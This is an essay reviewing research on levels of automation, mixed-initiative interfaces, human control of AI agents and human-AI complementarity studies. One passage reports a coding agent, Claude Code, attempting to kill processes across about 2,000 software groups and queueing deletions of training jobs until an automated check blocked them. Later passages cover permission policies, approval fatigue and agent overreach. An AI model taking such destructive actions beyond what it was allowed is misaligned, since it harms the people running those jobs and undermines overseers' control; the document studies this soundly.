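An agent's level of automation depends on which decision you look at, and it's hard to say what counts as one decision. A coding agent that asks before changing anything is at level 5 for choosing a fix, but at level 7 for choosing which file to open next. The programmer alone decided that the bug was worth fixing. The agent may make hundreds of choices in an hour.

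The same difficulty came up in research on nuclear power plants. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 1998 simulator experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications by calculating how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices were active, in some versions subtracting the work people did by hand. None of the formulas reproduced the experts' classification, and by choosing among formulas they could justify almost any level for a scenario. This is less of a problem for a single decision aid than for a whole plant, which contains many automatic devices, but a coding agent seems closer to the plant.

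### Recovering after the automation fails

The case for limiting the level of automation depends partly on how people perform when a machine fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had students solve navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from experts' knowledge. They compared several levels of automation, from manual to fully automated, and then made the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and students who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

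Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had made the students process the information passively instead of actively. The students had little time to lose a skill during a laboratory experiment, so the result is better evidence that automation reduces awareness than that it causes deskilling.

Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to be conclusive. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They expected what they call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes performance better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the name in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the phrase "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". DOA stands for degree of automation, a ranking that counts both a higher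 level and a later function as more automation.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by the measured result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
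|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Results varied a lot between experiments. In two of them, people rated their workload much higher with more automation. Situation awareness improved in one of those two and in one other experiment.

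The drop in performance after a failure seemed much larger when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and two people who worked on the meta-analysis had also worked on both, so the pattern needs more confirmation than the correlation suggests. Onnasch and her co-authors suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of what is going on. This would be very useful to a designer, and it supports the advice for air traffic control.

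Rankings also leave out the size of each effect, which a designer needs to know. Suppose more automation saves one minute on each of 1,000 tasks, or about 17 hours in all, but worsens the damage from the one task that fails. The company saves time overall if the added damage is ten hours and loses time if it is 30, but both cases could produce the same correlations.

### Nuclear crews who didn't fit the pattern

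Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to professionals at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and had no clear effect in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed by hand after the automation failed, and it found no clear effect. This is too little evidence to show whether the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals.

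Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the scenarios, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close.

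More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with the failure. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, though the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). However, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. This result was much stronger, and Jamieson and Skraaning marked it as support for the lumberjack model in their 2018 slides.

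Two other studies had similar results. In an experiment at a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The slides list the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it's unclear how far the results apply to professionals. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers found 17 occasions when a crew had probably been out of the loop, but concluded, after experts analysed them, that the expected drop in performance was absent.

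Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with the valve wasn't a proper test. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working, and they would expect a working system for managing faults to help people more when it does more. They are right that this differs from most experiments in the meta-analysis. But automation can also cause trouble when it works as designed, as the autopilot did when it hid the loss of engine power on the Boeing 747 flight Strauch described.

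Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. Operators rated how important different plant readings were. But a trained operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and would probably have known that it was important before the experiment began. The rise in measured situation awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

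Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few. By a standard calculation, a study that compares eight crews under two settings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Such a study could easily miss a smaller difference that still mattered in a nuclear plant. The eight-crew study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether settings that helped in normal work worsened performance after a failure.

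Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' reports deserved more weight, because the questions put to operators were the most direct measure of the predicted problem. The reports are some evidence, although people can dislike a system that helps them. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and remained sceptical. They suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory was too small to matter.

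Other studies of complex work don't settle the disagreement. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants, and found that the highest level of automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Balfe's study of railway signalling, reported in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level. But automation can keep working while the railway is disrupted, so the study doesn't show how well signallers would take over if the automation failed.

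### Trouble with a single ladder

Some designers and users of automated systems have tried the levels and dropped them. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report to the FAA about airlines that had taught pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. After some experience, several of the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the flight director, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately or in different combinations. The airlines began to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

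Parasuraman and colleagues' model partly addresses this complaint because it gives a system four levels instead of one. But the autopilot and the automatic throttle both carry out actions, so the model doesn't give them separate levels. A designer could give every device its own set of levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the result would describe only one cockpit and no longer support general predictions.

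Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said his technical group had been discussing the levels of automation for five or six meetings, and asked whether anyone there found them useful. Nobody said yes. This was only one room of engineers, but the levels should help people like them.

A level also doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* mentions this among the criticisms discussed by David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University who has argued for improving the levels instead of abandoning them. If the coding agent's fix charges customers a third time, the company can't decide whether to blame the programmer just by knowing that the agent was at level 7. The ladder also suggests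 that a person must lose control as automation increases, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes. Companies have nevertheless built similar ladders for AI agents.

### Why a machine can't simply take a person's place

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for comparisons like the Fitts list. Dekker and Woods thought Parasuraman and colleagues' model shared the list's flaw of treating a job as a fixed set of tasks that a designer can divide between people and machines.

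Dekker and Woods argued that when a machine takes over some tasks, the person gains new ones, such as instructing the machine, following what it is doing, interpreting its results and noticing when it has gone wrong. These tasks require different knowledge, so the strengths and weaknesses the designer first considered may no longer be the ones that matter. For example, if a program finds the termination clauses in a company's contracts, the lawyer has less to read but now needs to know what kinds of wording the program misses.

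Like Jordan, Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together. In practice, this meant that people should be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it easily. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, which Woods wrote with Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, was prompted by a US Defense Science Board report. It disputes several misconceptions about autonomous systems, including the idea that machines with more autonomy will work as simple substitutes for people.

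Parasuraman and colleagues had already granted much of this. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can require the operator to coordinate in new ways. Their criteria of situation awareness, complacency and skill would make little sense if a machine could replace a person without affecting the rest of the job.

Parasuraman and colleagues still disagree with Dekker and Woods about where to begin. Parasuraman and colleagues start with a task, divide it into functions and check how automating each one affects people. Dekker and Woods doubt that the original task will still exist after automation. A designer could compromise by building a prototype, watching people use it and listing the tasks again before choosing new levels of automation. That works better for a control room with a few known procedures than for an AI agent that people use in ways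 its designers never see.

The levels help with a decision that the critics' advice leaves open. Even if a programmer can see everything a coding agent does, someone has to decide whether it may change the payment system without asking. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that people shouldn't keep a model that predicts poorly just because its critics have no better one. But the distinction between asking first and acting first can be useful for setting permissions even if the level doesn't predict how well people will perform.

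### Mapping who depends on whom

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson and his colleagues argued that existing ways of designing cooperation between people and machines, including function allocation and mixed initiative, all relied on levels of autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich later proposed replacing the levels with interdependence analysis, part of an approach they call coactive design. They want machines to get better at working with people as the machines become more capable in general.

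In an interdependence analysis, the designer breaks a job into steps and lists what each step requires. For each step, the designer asks whether the person or machine assigned to it can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help or can't do it at all. The designer then asks whether a partner has to be involved or could make the work faster or more reliable. To support each useful form of help, the design may need to let the partner see what is happening, predict what will happen next or redirect the work.

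The bug that charges customers twice might produce a table like this one.

| Step | The agent by itself | What the programmer adds | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Can manage, but not reliably | Knows about the second payment program | A list of the files the agent read |
| Choose a fix | Can manage, but not reliably | Knows what the company promised customers | The options the agent rejected, with reasons |
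| Test the fix | Can manage | Knows which cases have caused trouble before | A way to add a test while the agent works |
| Refund the customers | Can't, without access to the accounts | Has to approve the refunds | A list of the affected customers |

The table of levels shows that the agent finds the cause at level 7 under both settings. The interdependence table also shows that the programmer could catch a mistake at that step, and what they would need to see to do so. It also shows why asking permission for every change may not help much, since the programmer is most useful before the agent has chosen a fix.

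This takes much more work than choosing a level. If a job has 40 steps, and either partner could do each step with or without the other's help, the designer has to consider four arrangements per step, or 160 in all. The designer also has to know in advance what each partner can do. That may be reasonable for a robot with one job, but a general-purpose agent might fix a payment bug in the morning and rewrite a database in the afternoon, for users whose knowledge the designer can only guess. The programmer and the agent would then have to work out the dependencies during the task, because nobody else is there to do it.

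## Who takes the initiative, the user or the machine

When a person and an agent divide a job as they go, one of them has to start each step. For example, when they are writing software, the programmer can ask for a test, the agent can suggest one, or the agent can run one without mentioning it. Interface designers argued in the 1990s about who should take the initiative. Agents at the time recommended films and web pages, and their mistakes did little harm.

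### Shneiderman and Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate about whether people should operate their software or delegate work to it. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want to change, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder program, for example, showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and users moved sliders to remove the ones that were too long.

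Shneiderman's best argument was that people notice things they weren't looking for. His group plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment, and unexpected lines appeared. The researchers suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the points, they found a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern like that. He also thought that people who feel in control of a program take responsibility for what it does, while talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer.

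Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built agents that learned a user's interests and acted on the user's behalf. A user of her Kasbah system could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. Maes argued that the web was too large and disorganised to display on a chart, and that most of its users had no training. Her best argument applied beyond the web. A better interface makes a job easier but still leaves the user to do it, and Maes said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for the task.

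Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting software that adapts out of sight if users can still predict how it will respond, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature without changing what the pedal does. Maes agreed that agents need a good interface alongside them and that users must be able to bypass them. She admitted that she would never learn about cars by having a mechanic fix hers, but said she would rather learn about other things. She had also deliberately chosen uses for agents in which mistakes do little harm.

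Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. Shneiderman mostly designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for people who spent a couple of hours a week on the web. That seems right, and it limits how far her case for delegation extends. A coding agent with access to a payment system can do far more damage than an agent that recommends films, so delegating to it requires some way to decide when it should check with the user.

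### When to act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, published in 1999 by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, sets out twelve principles for designs in which either the person or the machine may start an action, depending on the situation. They include allowing for uncertainty about what the user wants, choosing a good moment to offer help, and making that help easy to refuse. Horvitz also recommended that the machine do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain.

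Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. His team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

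To choose between these options, the designer gives each possible outcome a value, or utility. The numbers below are made up. Doing nothing still has some value when the user wants an appointment, because the user can enter it by hand.

| What the machine does | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 100 | 0 |
| Asks | 85 | 80 |
| Does nothing | 40 | 100 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment. The expected utility of each option is its two values, weighted by how likely they are:

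- Acting: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p
- Asking: 85p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 5p
- Doing nothing: 40p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 60p

Asking is better than doing nothing when 80 + 5p exceeds 100 − 60p, that is, when p is above 20/65, or about 0.31. Acting is better than asking when 100p exceeds 80 + 5p, that is, when p is above 80/95, or about 0.84. The machine should therefore do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.84, and act above 0.84. At p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 82.5, doing nothing 70, and acting 50.

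Suppose the machine also emails an invitation to forty people, so that an unwanted appointment is embarrassing. If the value of acting by mistake falls from 0 to −100, the expected utility of acting becomes 200p − 100, and the machine should act only when p is above about 0.92. The lower threshold stays at 0.31, because it depends only on the values of asking and doing nothing. When mistakes are more harmful, the machine therefore asks in cases where it would previously have acted.

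Horvitz let the values change with the situation. For example, an interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating, and his team found that people wanted help later when messages were longer. But the rule still covers only one decision at a time, while users get tired of repeated questions. If constant questions reduced both values of asking by 20 points, the machine should ask only when p is between about 0.62 and 0.63. Tired users may also answer carelessly, which makes asking less useful when the machine relies on it.

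The rule also leaves out the value of practice unless the designer adds it. If entering an appointment by hand were worth an extra 10 points because the user learned something, the lower threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.36. People need little practice with calendars, but Bainbridge's operators needed practice to be able to take over. A designer who counts only the convenience of each action could automate away a skill even if each choice looked reasonable.

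A modern coding agent may be almost certain that the programmer wants a bug fixed and still choose a fix the programmer would hate. For p, the designer would therefore have to estimate how likely the programmer is to want that particular fix, which is much harder than recognising a request for a meeting.

Designers of current agents often sort actions by risk instead of calculating utilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version with three tiers, in which the agent reads files without asking, notifies the user when it saves a draft email and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible. Some platforms also let a person change the details of an action before it goes ahead, which Amazon's Bedrock Agents can do by handing back control, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*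 (2026).

An agent can also learn the thresholds from its user, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is risky if the user approved them carelessly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to specify whether a refusal applies to one command or to the agent's whole approach.

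### Control and automation as two dimensions

Both the tiers and the ten levels of automation are based on the assumption that the person gives up control as the machine does more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) instead treated human control and automation as separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
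| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A well-designed digital camera |
| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman didn't want every design to have high levels of both automation and human control. An airbag has to work before anyone could approve it, and a pianist plays partly for the satisfaction of mastering the piano. Shneiderman also thought people could have too much control. Pilots, for example, can't engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

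*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* gives the digital camera as an example of high control and high automation. A phone adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer previews the picture, chooses when to take it, and can tap a face to focus on it. The automation gives photographers better control of the picture and leaves them the decisions most of them want to make, although they have less control of the aperture unless the camera lets them set it.

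Shneiderman learned early how much this depends on feedback. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent, and Alan Wexelblat used it to take pictures during one of their debates. Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the slides showed a sharp poster behind two blurred speakers. That camera automated the focusing too, but Wexelblat discovered the problem only after the slides came back.

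An agent that works unattended for hours is in some ways closer to that older camera. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight that try to improve test scores and return finished code by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The engineers set the goal, decide what the agents may touch and choose whether to accept the code, but they can't control a choice an agent makes while they are asleep unless it stops and waits for them.

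An agent that misunderstands the goal 20 minutes into a six-hour run can waste the rest of the run, or even cause damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check caught the commands before they ran.

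People can try to keep control by setting rules in advance, but rules may protect them less than they expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared writing rules beforehand with approving each action. In an initial sample of 94 people, which also included a group with automated review, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approvals. Checking partway through a task may work better than checking only at the end. Salerno and colleagues describe a 48-person experiment by Zhou and others in which participants preferred confirmations during the task to a single one when it finished.

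An unattended agent could be high on both dimensions if its limits hold, its work is reversible and somebody has time to review it. A camera's user can review a photo at a glance, but the time an engineer spends reviewing an agent's work reduces the time the automation saves. This brings back some of the trade-off that Shneiderman wanted to escape.

Speed can also make control meaningless. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, however much formal authority the traders have. Shneiderman himself called for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, designers can describe almost any system with a stop button as high in human control.

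### Scales based on the user's role

Many current scales for AI agents nevertheless return to a single series of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. It illustrates each level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
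|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs the research |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads the reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore | Gives advice and requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Chooses the sources, the data and a format for the report | Supplies passwords and confirms the format |
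| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report | Watches a log and can switch the agent off |

The model and its tools are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A company can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, perhaps because the user wants to learn the work. Other organisations have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

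In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Lassiter and Bent compare this scale with several others. Morris and colleagues rank the AI's role, from tool to fully autonomous agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. The OECD has four levels, based on whether a person decides, approves, can intervene or is not involved.

The same agent can rank low on one of these scales and high on another. The coding agent that asks before changing a file, for example, has low autonomy, the second of four levels on the OECD's scale, because it acts only with approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it could be at level 4 of 5 because the user only approves its actions. Anyone comparing two agents therefore has to know which scale their makers used.

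Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by the least help it needs from a user to pass a set of tasks. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that never consults anyone and usually fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would be rated low even though it acts alone.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Feng et al., 2026) concludes that an agent whose approvers agree to everything is operating at a higher level of autonomy than its stated one. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal.

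### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, a coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

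Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action can refuse one and so has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent comparison, based on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The figures below cover only Claude Code, but the two sets of users are different.

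| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes at its peak in January | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stopped to ask | More than users interrupted | About 3% |

The last row matters most for mixed initiative. In Anthropic's data, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the developers' logs, people interrupted more often than the agent asked. Differences in the users, the months covered and the way questions were recognised could all contribute to this disagreement, so it isn't safe to conclude from either source alone that agents ask when they should.

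Baumann and colleagues also counted how often users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Users did so after about 46% of prompts, at similar rates whether the agent had written all of the code or none of it. People who let an agent run therefore still exercise considerable control, but mostly after the work is done.

By August, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take some other action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. But paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users rejected Claude Code's plans more often, 39% of the time. They may find a plan easier to judge than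 a single command, or they may have more to say about the direction of the work.

Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. The check reviews each action, lets safe ones go ahead and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it goes back to asking for approvals. Users can switch the check off, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The February figures come from before this change, when people had to choose to let the agent run without asking them.

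## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

Approving an agent's commands or correcting its code takes time the agent was supposed to save, so it matters whether the person's involvement improves the work. A person can do better with a machine than without one even if the machine would do better still by itself. For example, a beginner who copies a chess program's moves plays far better than before, but no better than the program. Synergy is a stronger result, in which the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

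In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" to mean that a person and a machine together do better than the person alone. Engelbart might have asked for more, since a person can score higher without understanding anything better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses "complementarity" for the stronger result, in which the two together do better than either alone. It treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so even a tiny gain counts.

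If a person is kept involved to improve the work, there usually has to be synergy, meaning that the person and machine together do better than either alone. Otherwise, a company that cares only about quality should use whichever of the two is better alone. If the machine can't legally or safely work by itself, the combination only has to do better than the person alone. People may also want someone involved for reasons other than performance.

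### How many good answers a person can afford to spoil

Suppose a machine answers a question and a person then accepts or changes the answer. Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person repairs, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The pair is right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is greater than *a* only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means the person has to repair more answers than they spoil. That gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers if the person repairs half of the errors.

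| Machine's accuracy | Errors | Errors repaired | Correct answers | Share of correct answers the person must stay below spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 700 | 21.4% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

If a machine is right 99% of the time, a person checking its answers improves on the machine alone only if they are more than 99 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. Few people can tell right answers from wrong ones that well unless the errors are obvious.

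It may also be optimistic to assume that a person repairs half of the machine's errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among the more experienced. If a person repairs only 20% of the errors of a machine that is right 90% of the time, they must spoil less than 2.2% of its correct answers for the pair to do better than the machine alone.

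The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing a dangerous clause in a contract is 20 times as bad as spoiling a good one, a lawyer checking the 99% machine can spoil up to about 10% of its correct answers, instead of 0.5%, and still improve on it. If the person alone is better than the machine, synergy requires the pair to beat the person too.

### The experiments up to 2023

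Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. The table gives the averages as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
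| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but there was no synergy. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

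Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often involves both coming up with an idea, which the person may do better, and routine work that a machine can do. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but the interval is −0.42 to 0.87, so we can't tell whether dividing the work helps.

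Whether a person and an AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which of them was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same kind of participants on two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either alone.

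By the condition above, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds and replaced at least 5.5% of its correct answers about hotel reviews with wrong ones. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

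Some features that designers had put a lot of work into, such as showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular system will perform. Most of the experiments also used simple classifiers that predate today's language models. And because Vaccaro and colleagues needed separate scores for the person and the AI, they had to leave out tasks that neither could do alone, where a partnership might be most useful.

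### Newer models and the same problem

One way to avoid spoiling good answers is to involve people only when the machine is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with over 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered science, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. People and the model answered separately, and a rule then picked one answer according to how confident each was.

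On 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the people's majority answer scored 49.9%. The rule raised the model's score to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The actual rule fell far short of that because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues then focused on the questions where the model was least confident. When people saw its two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. This is technically synergy, but the 0.6-point lead over the model amounts to less than one of the 122 test questions. People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions, and their improvement when the model was wrong wasn't statistically significant.

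Breaking a question into parts helped with some tasks but not others. People answered the parts the model was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers. On the low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for reading long documents and 10 points for looking up facts, but didn't improve it for detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because the parts were about the topic of a conversation instead of whether someone was lying.

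The participants weren't experts, and a specialist might well catch errors that they missed. But GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which leave a person fewer errors to fix. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar gap between what a pair could do and what it did. On one set of 717 questions, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 53.4% and people without help scored 46.1%. No rule for choosing between their answers beat Sonnet alone, though choosing perfectly would have scored 70.4%.

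There are also clear cases of synergy. Lawyers working with AI tools, for example, drafted contracts more reliably than either the lawyers or the tools did alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of managing stock with recommendations from a conventional optimisation program: a person decided, a language model decided, or the model made a proposal and a person made the final decision. The pair scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10%.

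That result is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants (p = 0.0001). But the experiment used only three patterns of demand, and the statistical test treated them as fixed. The result is therefore good evidence that people helped with these three patterns, but weaker evidence that they would help with others.

Medicine provides a striking example of a person and a machine failing to do better together than either alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and others in which doctors had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that could do much better than they did, whether because they didn't ask it the right things or because they didn't believe it.

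A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and others suggests how this can happen. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, even though the same shadow on a scan can mislead both a radiologist and a program. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the doctors' scores with it can't be used to judge how doctors would do with a current model.

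### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Some of the best randomised evidence on whether AI helps skilled people comes from programming. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had long worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster.

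People still quote the 19% figure, but it was measured with tools that are now almost two years old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that METR began in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks.

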